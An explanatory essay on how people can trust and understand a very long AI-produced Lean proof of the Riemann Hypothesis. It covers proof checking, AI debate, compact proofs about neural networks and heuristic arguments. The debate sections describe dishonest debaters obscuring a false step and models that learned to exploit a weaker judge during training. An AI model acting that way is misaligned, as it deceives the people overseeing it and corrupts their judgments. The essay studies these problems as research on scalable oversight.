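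Sampling works much better when errors are common. If 1 per cent of the lines were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. An accountant can often rely on such a sample, because a few wrong invoices hardly change a company's profit. But a single false step can ruin a proof. A reader who sampled 1,000 lines and found no mistakes could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 52,000 lines were wrong. She would have good reason to believe that most lines are correct, but hardly any reason to believe the theorem. At best, she would also understand how a few steps work.

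Reading only part of a proof is more useful if one mistake shows up throughout it, or if someone who knows the argument can be made to reveal where it is weak. Computer scientists have found ways to make both happen.

### Spreading an error through the whole proof

A probabilistically checkable proof is written so that a verifier can check it by reading a few randomly chosen bits (zeros and ones). In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra, showed that every formal proof can be rewritten this way. The verifier reads the same number of bits however long the proof is.

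A small example shows how rewriting spreads an error. Three bits, a, b and c, can be rewritten as a list with one entry for every possible selection of them. An entry is 0 if the selected bits have an even sum and 1 if the sum is odd.

| Selected bits | Entry if a, b, c are 1, 0, 1 | Entry if a, b, c are 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 0 |
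| a, c | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 |

The two originals differ in one bit, but their encodings differ in four of eight entries. With longer originals, changing one bit still changes half of the entries, because half of all selections include that bit.

The same idea works for the checks that a proof has to pass. Suppose there are a million checks, each recorded as 0 if the proof passes and 1 if it fails. If the proof passes them all, every selection of results adds up to 0. If it fails even one, exactly half of all selections have an odd sum. The verifier therefore picks a selection at random and rejects the proof if the sum is odd.

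The verifier doesn't have to carry out half a million checks to find that sum. If each check tests whether certain bits of the proof add up to an even number, the selected checks combine into one sum of bits, which the encoded proof contains as a single entry. Real proofs need more complicated checks, so their encodings also have to cover products of bits. A cheat might fill the table with entries that don't come from any proof, so the verifier also reads a few random entries that have to agree with each other, such as those for a, for b, and for a and b together.

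If the claim is false, one round of such queries exposes it with probability at least one half. The soundness error, which is the probability that a checking procedure accepts a false claim, is then at most

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

after 20 independent rounds, or about one in a million.

The simple encoding above is too long to use, since a proof of only 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Later encodings use polynomials and lengthen the proof far less, but producing one still takes much more computing than checking the original proof once. Con-leche checked all of Alpöge's proof in minutes, so anyone with a suitable computer may as well run Con-leche instead. The encoding makes more sense when one party has a powerful computer and thousands of others want to check its claims on their phones.

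The verifier doesn't have to trust the encoding's writer, but the writer must finish it before they can know which entries she will read. Otherwise the writer could make up answers to fit. In practice, the writer first publishes a short digital fingerprint of the whole encoding, and the verifier checks each entry she reads against it. She must then assume that nobody can produce two encodings with the same fingerprint. She also has to trust her own software, and she still needs the complete formal statement, including every definition it depends on.

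After the check, she has very good reason to believe that the formal statement has a valid proof. Tanswell and Berg would presumably say that this isn't properly mathematical justification, as they do of the Miller–Rabin test. But after a few dozen rounds, a bug in her software is probably a greater risk than an unlucky choice of bits. The bits she reads aren't steps of the argument, so the check explains nothing, and she learns even less about how the proof works than someone who reads 1,000 lines of Lean.

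### Questioning a prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover she doesn't trust, who may be far more powerful than she is. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) set out the two conditions the procedure must meet. It is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false one with more than a small probability.

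Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in 1986 about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Let G be six points joined in a ring, and let H be six points joined in two separate triangles. Each graph has six lines, with two meeting at every point. A prover claims that G and H are not isomorphic.

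1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. She shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph she started with.
4. If he is wrong, she rejects his claim.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always answer correctly. If they were isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G would look exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so he could only guess, and he would be wrong half the time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is again about one in a million.

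Nobody has found a method that is guaranteed to determine quickly whether any two large graphs are isomorphic, though small cases, such as a ring and two triangles, are easy to tell apart. If two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can give the relabelling that turns one into the other as a certificate. Nobody knows an equally short certificate that always works when they are not isomorphic, but a prover can still convince the verifier by answering 20 questions. Interactive proofs also exist, as Amit and colleagues note, for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time.

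The verifier now has good reason to believe that the graphs differ, but she can't easily convince anyone else. If she shows a friend a record of the 20 rounds, the friend has to take her word that she kept the coin tosses secret. A formal proof, by contrast, can convince anyone who runs a checker on it. The verifier doesn't have an explanation either, because the prover never has to say how the graphs differ.

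These calculations assume a verifier who makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person's questioning of a language model as an interactive proof, without assuming that the verifier is ideal or that the rounds are independent. Occasional slips do little damage. If the verifier overlooks one wrong answer in 20, the soundness error after 20 rounds rises from about 1 in a million to about 2.5 in a million. A lasting misunderstanding is much worse. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the verifier has misunderstood the procedure and would accept anything, extra rounds cannot bring the error below 1 in 1,000.

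### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A verifier who follows the rules of the graph protocol learns only that the graphs differ, because she already knows the correct answer to every question she asks. She could cheat, though, by sending a third graph to find out which of the two it matches. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else, even if she breaks the rules.

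Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an example based on colouring maps. Some maps need only three colours, but finding a way to colour a large map with three can be extremely hard. Suppose a prover has found such a colouring and wants to convince a sceptic that it exists without revealing it.

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example by turning everything red into blue, everything blue into green and everything green into red.
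2. He puts a card with each country's new colour into a sealed envelope.
3. The sceptic chooses a border and opens the envelopes for the countries on either side.
4. If the colours match, she rejects his claim. If they differ, he destroys the envelopes and they start again with a new random swap.

If the map has 100 borders and three colours aren't enough, at least one border must have the same colour on both sides. The sceptic has at least a 1 in 100 chance of choosing such a border in each round, so a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of surviving 1,375 rounds.

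In each round, the sceptic sees only two different colours in random order. She could have produced the whole record without the prover by picking two different colours at random each time, so it can't contain any information about his colouring. Computers use cryptography instead of envelopes, so the guarantee depends on certain calculations being too hard to carry out.

For any formal statement and any maximum length, a computer can construct an enormous map that needs only three colours if and only if the statement has a formal proof within that length. Anyone who has such a proof can turn it into a colouring. Alpöge published 17 million lines that people can study, but in principle he could have used a colouring to convince the world that the Riemann Hypothesis has a formal proof without publishing any of that proof. Mathematicians would then have had good reason to believe the hypothesis,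 but no information about why it is true.

### Models trained to prove their answers

The theory assumes that a prover with the necessary skill exists. Amit and colleagues trained language models to fill this role, because even if a model gets 90 per cent of algebra questions right, a user doesn't know whether its answer to her question is correct. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier, which is a program that people have written and proved sound. The verifier rejects wrong answers with high probability, whichever model they come from. A badly trained model can therefore waste the user's time but will rarely mislead her.

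They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The certificate is a pair of numbers, like the 7 and 3 that a certifying algorithm returned for 1,071 and 462. No such pair can make a wrong answer pass, so the soundness error is zero. The models had only 6.3 million parameters, and the test used 1,000 input pairs that they hadn't seen in training.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
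|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Answers with proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, followed by practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, more than a third of the answers were correct but had no valid proof, so a cautious user would have had to discard them. When practicing with the verifier, the model produced its own proofs and learned from those the verifier accepted. This helped, but it took four million training steps, while the other methods took 100,000. The intermediate steps in the last row came from Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The model also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than its training examples spelled out.

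The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce certificates, but this task hardly needs them, since a simple program can compute the divisor. Amit and colleagues also note that their methods require a separate model for each task. For most of what people ask chatbots, nobody has a verifier with a proven soundness error. In the prover–verifier games that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes, the verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Researchers often train such verifiers along with the prover to get more legible solutions, but usually nobody has ruled out every way of fooling a trained verifier.

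When the fixed verifier accepts, the user has good reason to believe that particular answer. In this case the certificate also gives a small explanation of the answer, by showing why no larger number can divide both, but it doesn't explain why the model produced it. Related methods can prove which model produced an output, which *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls a "proof of inference", but such a proof doesn't show that the output is true.

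### Two systems and one disputed step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two systems argue about an answer, and a person judges which is right. The debaters narrow their disagreement down to one step, so the judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. The claim also doesn't need to be stated formally.

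Suppose one debater claims that a list of 17,374,215 numbers adds up to a certain total, and the other denies it. The first debater gives a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original total. If the original total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total, and the first debater splits it in the same way, until only one number is in dispute. This takes up to 25 rounds, because the list has more than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) numbers. The judge does one addition per round and reads only the final disputed number in the list.

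Long proofs can be split in the same way, since a proof is correct if both halves are. Alpöge's code doesn't need this, because a critic who knew of a bad line could point to it, and kernels check every line anyway. Splitting is useful when nobody has written out the whole argument, because the debaters then have to write only the parts in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system proposes a large change to a company's software, and its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

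When the first debater wins, the judge has good reason to believe the claim only if she also has good reason to think the opponent was trying to find a mistake and could have found one. If the debaters are copies of the same model, the opponent may miss a mistake because they share a blind spot. The judge learns something about one step, but not why the whole claim is true. She learns more when the first debater loses, because she then sees where the argument failed.

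### When nobody can find the flaw

Experiments with debate revealed a serious weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into smaller ones so that neither side can tell which of them is false.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and 8,051 into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Her opponent picks the range with 83 in it, and a few rounds later the judge divides 8,051 by 83 and sees that the claim was false. Suppose instead that the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly find out that it isn't prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The opponent knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, he will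 probably pick a true one and lose.

If an argument has 17 million steps and one flaw that nobody can locate, an opponent who chose halves at random would reach the flaw in about one debate in 17 million, the same odds as a judge finding it by reading one random line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the rules so the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In their version, a prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover gains or loses points depending on whether it was right and how far off the estimate was. The chosen claim becomes the subject of the next round, and a person judges the last claim.

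Suppose exactly one of ten smaller claims is false and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. To keep the example short, let a person judge the chosen claim straight away. If the prover says that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 points when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

It would do no better by saying that 90 per cent is too high. It no longer benefits from hiding the flaw, and the estimator can still reject the original claim because it is sure that one of the ten is false.

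The theory assumes that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim in its argument correctly. It also requires the estimator to have more computing power than the prover, and the amount needed grows so quickly with the number of claims per round that this number has to stay small. The person must judge the last step correctly, and training must lead the systems to the strategies the theory describes. Even if all this holds, the guarantee is only an average over many questions, so an individual verdict can be wrong.

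The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If a tenth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, most would still support the drug. A mathematical proof is much more fragile, because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ, such that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a proof split into halves, ρ is 2, because an error in either half invalidates the whole proof. They guarantee an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate of depth d. With 25 halvings this is 1/2²⁶, or about 1 in 67 million, which is probably far too little to train a system on.

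Without stability, an honest prover may lose even when it is right, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could provide Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less precise ones. This division seems right. An earlier preprint of their theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which three of the authors later found and corrected. The acknowledgements in the July 2026 version thank Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of the proof.

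*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents simpler rules with a guarantee that holds in the worst case, not just on average. The rules work for exactly the same stable problems, so they are still a poor fit for long mathematical proofs.

### How well judges do

Most experiments test a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads a short exchange and picks a side. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

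Human judges chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. They didn't improve when they instead questioned a single system that argued for one of the statements. Random guessing between the two statements would have been right half the time, so a single judge's verdict after the debate is weak justification for believing a statement. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

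AI judges started from a much higher level and gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped most when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered the question directly.

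None of this tests whether debaters can lead a person to the one bad step in a proof. One of the 2026 experiments that Carro and colleagues review comes closer, because it used debate to train models on mathematical reasoning with a weaker model as judge. The models became more accurate, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a safety case based on debate depends both on a trustworthy reward and on assumptions about how training converges, how widely the systems explore, and whether they use obfuscated arguments.

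Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, debate offers explanations, but in these experiments every judge who read a debate got one explanation for the true statement and one for the false statement. When panels of similar judges discussed these explanations, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. On more diverse panels, the opposite happened.

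## Whether an unreadable proof can be turned into understanding

After machines accepted Alpöge's proof, mathematicians still wanted to know why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Within two weeks, several people had shortened the proof or tried to write it out in ordinary mathematics. Whether their work explains the result depends partly on what makes a proof explanatory, which philosophers disagree about.

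### Theories of explanatory proof

The digits 1 to 9 on a calculator form a three-by-three square. If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal and then type them again in reverse, you get a six-digit number, such as 123321 from the bottom row. There are 16 such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. The philosopher Marc Lange uses this example because it has two very different proofs.

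The brute-force proof divides each of the 16 numbers by 37. The other proof starts from the fact that the digits in a line are evenly spaced, so we can call them a, a + d and a + 2d. The six-digit number is then

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 37 × 33. Both proofs are short and completely certain, but most people would say that only the algebra explains why the claim is true.

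Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem. If we change that property and keep the idea of the proof, we should get other theorems. The algebra passes this test. It uses only the even spacing of the digits, so it also covers 135531, although 1, 3 and 5 don't form a line on the keypad. If the spacing is uneven, as in 124421, the algebra no longer works, and dividing by 37 leaves a remainder of 27. Nobody could predict either result from the 16 divisions. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that no proof is explanatory in itself, because whether it explains depends on what the reader wants to know.

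In the 1980s Philip Kitcher argued that to explain is to unify, and that good explanations derive many results from a few patterns of argument. The algebra follows a common pattern of writing a number in terms of its digits and taking out a common factor. But checking every case is also a pattern, and it works for any finite list. Kitcher tried to exclude patterns loose enough to fit anything. In 2008 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu gave a harder counterexample, Alfred Tarski's mechanical procedure that can settle every elementary statement about the real numbers. It unifies the subject about as well as anything could, yet the mathematician Gregory Brumfiel looked for other proofs of results it had already settled.

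Lange's own account starts from what people find striking about a result. The striking feature here is that all 16 numbers have the same factor, so an explanation should use something else they share. The algebra does this, whereas the divisions make the result look like a coincidence. This account seems to capture what people want from an explanation, but it also makes explanation depend on the audience. The code for the Riemann Hypothesis might contain a pattern that would strike any number theorist who saw it, but nobody has yet read enough of the code to notice one.

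In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the Fields Medallist William Thurston measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". As a young man, he had proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that others left the subject because they expected him to finish it soon and found it hard to learn his way of thinking from his papers. Terence Tao made a similar complaint about the AI proof, according to the same column, saying "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and comparing the method to strip-mining.

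### Truths that may have no short explanation

Some theorems may have no illuminating proof. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and their computers did about 10¹⁴ calculations to cover the ones that mattered to the proof. *"Mere" correctness of a proof* (Shipman, 2018) quotes the mathematician Timothy Chow, who found it hard to imagine an explanatory proof of this theorem without brute-force calculation.

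Chow also argued more generally that theorems about some families of problems, including checkers on larger and larger boards, can't all have short proofs, because the computing time needed to solve these problems grows exponentially. Shipman replied that this doesn't follow if "short" means the length grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Nobody has ruled out that every such theorem has a short proof that would take exponentially long to find.

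An older argument does show that some theorems have only extremely long proofs. Suppose that every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking whether any text up to that length proves it. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for a consistent system with enough arithmetic. Some theorems therefore have no proof within that limit, and the same is true of any other limit that a computer could calculate from n.

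Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, also shows that a proof's length can depend heavily on the language it is written in. If 11 pigeons share 10 holes, at least two must share a hole, and anyone can see why. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, a very simple proof system whose steps resemble those of the Pythagorean triples proof, the shortest proofs of such claims grow exponentially with the number of holes. Stephen Cook had already found much shorter proofs in 1976 by allowing a proof to introduce definitions. His definitions reduce the case of 11 pigeons and 10 holes to 10 pigeons and 9 holes, and so on down to two pigeons in one hole.

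Stronger axioms can shorten a proof too. Logicians can construct a sentence that is true if and only if it has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true and can be proved in Peano arithmetic by checking every shorter text, but that proof is too long for anyone to write down. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent shortens the proof to a few pages.

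We can't infer from any of this how long a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has to be. Finding a shorter version shows that a proof of that length exists, but nobody knows how to rule out an even shorter one in a language as rich as Lean's. Logicians haven't even found a significant lower bound on the length of proofs that use only the ordinary textbook rules for "and", "or" and "not".

### How the Riemann proof shrank

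Alpöge wrote in his announcement that he expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", thezvi reports. Outsiders made the first attempt, in a project called rh-trim. According to ITHome, the project found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. An automated search looked for results that the final theorems never use, but removing them would have cut the code by only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Most of the code therefore contributes to the proof, even if inefficiently.

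Luke Sernau's rewrite of 25 November, the compact edition, was more successful. He and his colleagues at Anthropic also released a longer edition for readers, with documentation and a guide to the structure. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the researchers gave directions and suggestions. The table uses ITHome's figures for both editions.

| | Original | Reader's edition | Compact edition |
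|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 15 million | About 300,000 | About 76,000 |
| All lines, with comments and blank lines | 17.4 million | 477,000 | 113,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |

Sernau did reveal a little about his method. He "unrolled" the definitions, replacing each one with what it stands for, until he had one long, flat proof. Steps that had been many files apart were now next to each other, so he could look for simplifications across them. Then he packed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed different mathematics, and he managed to avoid everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems that mathematicians once used to try to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

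Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November. It compiled without errors, and its five theorems were identical to the originals. In its strictest mode, Comparator ran six kernels on the proof and reported "Your solution is okay!" after five hours. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow Comparator's sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

The proof may well get shorter still. A commenter called jychang complained that Anthropic had finished first, when jychang's own version was about 70 per cent done at 35,000 lines. At that rate it would have come to about 50,000 lines.

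ITHome also estimated that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate is worthless because ITHome got it by scaling down Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages. The number theorist Abhishek Saha guessed that mathematicians working together could shorten the proof to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

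### Writing the proof out for people

Torres reports that on the day of the announcement, Tao compared three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a readable proof about Euler's equations for fluids, followed by a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The least digested was the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which existed only in Lean. This order gives little indication of which result is best justified. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and meant for human readers. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

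People have since tried to understand the Lean proof. An online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components and summarizes it in three sentences. In rough outline, a zero of the zeta function with real part β makes a weighted count of the primes up to x swing by about x^β. For x = 10¹², that is about a million if β is 0.5, but about 16 million if β is 0.6. Alpöge and Claude's main estimate shows that, over certain long ranges of x, the swings in one direction stay close to the size expected for β = 0.5. A zero with a larger real part would eventually break this limit, so there can't be one. The nontrivial zeros also come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so none can have a real part below 0.5 either.

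A mathematician who follows this understands how the last part of the proof works, but most of the difficulty is in the main estimate. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account by Rubinstein. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In a much simpler case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be 0. The objects in the proof come from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √x of them together, which is about a million when x = 10¹².

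The shorter accounts leave out much of this difficult part. Rubinstein's guide grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day. It works through the simplest case, which involves a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate, but the general estimate still depends on his thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from a similar estimate, but she says she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound that the derivation needs.

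Longer accounts try to cover the whole proof. The project rh-lean-roadmap published one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared one of 1,155. AI systems did much of the work on both, and by about 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review, according to Root.cz. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that his team used its own AI platform to produce what seems to be the first readable account of the whole proof, with a much clearer logical structure. The other two accounts may also have a claim to being first. A mistake in any of these accounts would mislead readers about how the proof works, but it wouldn't cast doubt on the Riemann Hypothesis, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on them.

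On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had built on the proof, extending its method to some of the Dedekind zeta functions that Alpöge's theorems don't cover. Axiom Math's formal proof assumes three published theorems as axioms, and people still have to check that the formal versions of those theorems match the published ones. If the extension is correct, the original proof does well on Steiner's test, since a variation of it gives a new theorem. Thurston would still have asked whether any person now thinks more clearly about prime numbers.

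### Is a shorter proof easier to understand?

Anthropic's two editions suggest that a short proof isn't always more explanatory than a much longer one, contrary to Shipman's view that "any short proof is 'explanatory' compared to any much longer proof". The edition meant for readers has about four times as many lines of code as the compact one, even without its comments. Shipman's view also fits badly with his remark that zero-knowledge proofs are the "gold standard" for proofs that explain nothing, since these proofs can be short under strong cryptographic assumptions.

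A proof can be short enough to read and still be hard to understand. In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes receiving a proof, found by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, that solved a problem he had posed in 2015. It was just over seven pages long and looked well written, and he suspected it was correct. But although it was in his own field, he couldn't see the intuition behind it or keep all the notation in his head. He found it easier to write his own proof, which took two pages and established something slightly stronger. He admits that people usually find their own proofs easier to remember. Knowing the answer from the AI proof had also helped him.

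This is only one person's experience, and it is hard to measure how well someone understands a proof. Research on neural networks allows a more controlled test, because a claim about a network's behaviour can have both a very long proof and a much shorter one that uses an explanation of how the network works.

### Compact proofs of a network's performance

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Thomas Kwa and colleagues, tests whether an explanation of the algorithm a network uses makes it possible to prove with less computing that the network is usually right. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that algorithm from the numbers the network has learned.

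The network's task was to find the largest number in a list, which in the main experiments had four numbers from 0 to 63. The team trained networks from 151 random starting points and also tried other list lengths. Each network was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with a single attention head. The head gives each number in the list a weight and mixes the numbers in proportion to their weights. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers much more weight, so the largest usually dominates the mixture, and the network outputs the number that dominates.

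They wrote a program that takes a network's learned numbers and returns a percentage, and they proved that the network's true accuracy can never be lower than that percentage. The complete proof for one network consists of this general argument plus a record of the program's run, so they measured a proof's length by the amount of computing it needs. They compared 102 strategies of this kind.

Brute force means running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, almost as many as there are lines in Alpöge's proof. It gives the exact accuracy without anyone understanding the network. If each list had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ lists, and checking them all at a million per second would take over 36,000 years.

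A shorter proof uses the fact that the network fails only if the smaller numbers draw too much weight away from the largest, so only the worst cases need checking. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the list (which affects how the head distributes its weight), and whichever other number does the most harm. That leaves about 64³ = 262,144 combinations. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace more calculations with rough limits.

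| Proof strategy | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | About 99.9% |
| Examine only the worst combinations of three numbers | About 95% |
| Find the worst weights and the worst effects on the output separately | About 82% |
| Also treat the weights as depending almost entirely on size | About 80% |
| Also simplify the path from input to output that bypasses the head | About 62% |

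All of these guarantees are valid, but the lower ones are loose, because the networks were right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The third strategy, for example, combines the worst weights with the worst effects even if the two never occur in the same list.

The team found two signs that shorter proofs involve more understanding. First, shorter proofs generally had fewer numbers that must be treated as separate facts, a count the team used to estimate how much of a network's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained. Brute force has more than a billion, because the network produces 64 scores for every list. Second, the same short strategy gave better guarantees for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely.

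The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. A simple explanation never fits a network exactly, and a proof has to account for all the leftover errors. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each adds or subtracts 0.1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is typically about 1. If the right answer leads by only 5 points, the network is almost certainly right, but a short proof can't show it, because ruling out the worst case would require checking the errors one by one. In a network with many layers, the overestimates multiply. If each of three layers makes the worst-case error ten times too high, the final limit is a thousand times too high.

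The experiment shows that people who understand a network can write shorter proofs about it. But the researchers worked out the algorithm before they wrote the proofs, so the experiment doesn't show that a short proof will give understanding to someone who lacks it. An AI system might find equally short proofs that don't help people understand the network.

Later studies used compact proofs to test existing explanations. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects, a task with 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research teams had published different explanations of such networks, but neither was complete enough to give a useful guarantee. An explanation can therefore sound convincing and still omit too much to support a proof. With a fuller explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at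 least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, about three times faster than by checking every input.

Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer layers that apply a nonlinear function to many combined signals, which the earlier work had left out. Their networks added numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The researchers found that each unit in such a layer contributes something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, so formulas for the whole area could replace separate calculations for each input. These networks were also tiny, and nobody seems to have produced a useful compact proof for a large language model.

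### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to explain what networks do without proving it. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument gives an estimate by treating quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them. For the 100 leftovers, it would give an estimated total of about 1, whereas a proof has to allow for a total as high as 10.

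Suppose a network receives 20 random bits and does something dangerous only when two of its internal units are on. Unit A is on when bits 1 to 10 are all 1, and unit B is on when bits 6 to 15 are all 1. Each is on for one input in 1,024. If that is all we know, we presume independence and estimate the probability of danger as

1/1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1/1,048,576.

Then someone notices that the units share five bits. Whenever A is on, half of B's bits are already 1, so B needs only the other five, and the estimate becomes

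1/1,024 × 1/32 = 1/32,768.

The danger is 32 times as likely as it first seemed, but someone who tested the network on 1,000 random inputs would still have a 97 per cent chance of missing it. In such a small example, the revised estimate is exact. In a large network, a heuristic argument would include the connections that people or programs had found and treat everything else as unrelated. New discoveries can always change that estimate, but they cannot invalidate a valid proof.

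ARC hopes to use explanations of a network's behaviour to estimate how often the network will fail when the failures are too rare to show up in tests, and to detect when it gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. These explanations may be as large as the network itself, and ARC doesn't require that people be able to follow them. A program could use one to predict the network's behaviour, but people might still not understand why the network produced an output.

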